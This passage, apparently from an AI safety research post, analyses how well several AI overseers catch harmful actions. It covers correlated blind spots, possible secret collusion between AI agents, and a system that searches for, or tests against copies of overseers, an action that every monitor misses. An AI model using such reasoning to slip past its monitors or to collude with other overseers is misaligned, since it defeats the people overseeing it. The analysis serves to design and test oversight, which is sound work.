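Adding overseers can let more harm through. If one approval is enough for an action to go ahead, three overseers let through more harm than one. A majority vote also does worse than a single overseer if each overseer misses more than half of harmful actions. For example, if each misses 60 per cent, a majority of three misses 64.8 per cent. Condorcet analysed majorities in this way in 1785, so another proof would add little.

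The premise to question is that the overseers' errors are independent, since overseers trained on similar data may have the same blind spots. Suppose each of the three misses 10 per cent of harmful actions, including the same 5 per cent of all harmful actions, and their other errors are unrelated. If any overseer can block an action, adding a second reduces the share of harmful actions allowed from 10 to 5.3 per cent, but adding a third only reduces it to 5.0 per cent. Developers can check for shared blind spots by planting 1,000 harmful actions and counting how many two overseers both miss. They would expect about 10 if the errors were independent, and about 53 in this example.

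"Independent" could also mean that different companies built the overseers or that they can't send each other messages, but neither guarantees unrelated errors. Levine also warns that AI agents able to read each other's code might secretly collude against the people they work for. FairBot shows that programs can cooperate just by reading each other's code, so an overseer might approve a harmful action on purpose.

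Overseeing a system is harder if it can search for an action that all the overseers miss. Suppose three overseers each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions, their errors are unrelated, and any of them can block an action. If the system has 1,000 harmful actions to choose from, the chance that at least one gets past all three overseers is 63 per cent. With a million actions, it takes eight overseers to get this chance below 1 per cent, and each further tenfold increase requires one more. Adding overseers doesn't help if they share a blind spot that the system can find.

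This is the version worth proving in general, because it shows how many overseers are enough and when no number would be enough. It also passes the substitution test. The simple multiplication argument works for smoke detectors as well as for overseers, but this one doesn't, because a fire doesn't search for a room where every detector is broken.

The translation back has to state what the system risks by searching. If it can test its ideas against copies of the overseers, the 63 per cent figure is relevant. If it has to choose an action without knowing what they will miss, and the first blocked attempt leads to shutdown, its chance of success is one in a thousand. Developers can make such testing harder by restricting access to the overseers. They also need to consider whether the harmful actions they planted resemble those a capable system would choose.

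### Objections to the questions

Some theorems turn out to be valuable only decades later. Thornley's proposal for designing an AI that accepts shutdown works by dropping one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which they chose for other reasons. Those axioms would have passed the question about premises someone could deny, but one success can't show that the questions never rule out anything valuable. When proofs are easy to produce, passing over a valuable theorem does less harm, because someone can prove it when it is needed. This is less reassuring if nobody would recognize the need without having seen the theorem.

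Researchers exploring a new subject may also need more freedom than these questions allow. Gillen argues in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that without curiosity, researchers easily drift away from the deep confusions they need to resolve. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) finds it hard even to imagine how experiments would be relevant to this kind of work. Bessis could not have answered the seven questions when he only sensed that something like his theorem should exist.

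That is a good reason not to use the questions to judge early work on definitions. The questions apply once someone has a definite claim and wants to present its proof as evidence about AI. Gillen also thinks that most AI safety research, including his team's, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. Researchers who expect superintelligence soon have more reason to ask early what a theorem would change.

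The most serious objection is that the questions come from cases whose outcomes we already know, and it is easy to find merits in a theorem that succeeded. Even if a worthless theorem had only a 30 per cent chance of seeming to pass each question, independently of the others, it would seem to pass at least one of the seven 92 per cent of the time, so passing one or two is not enough.

In a fair test, judges would answer the questions before anyone attempts the proofs, without knowing who proposed the theorems. Two years later, other people could check which results had changed an experiment or a design. The test would have to include theorems that the judges rated poorly, since otherwise nobody would learn whether the questions had led them to reject something useful. Resolution would be well placed to try this. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million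 in base funding for Resolution, and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, for work that includes finding obstacles to alignment.
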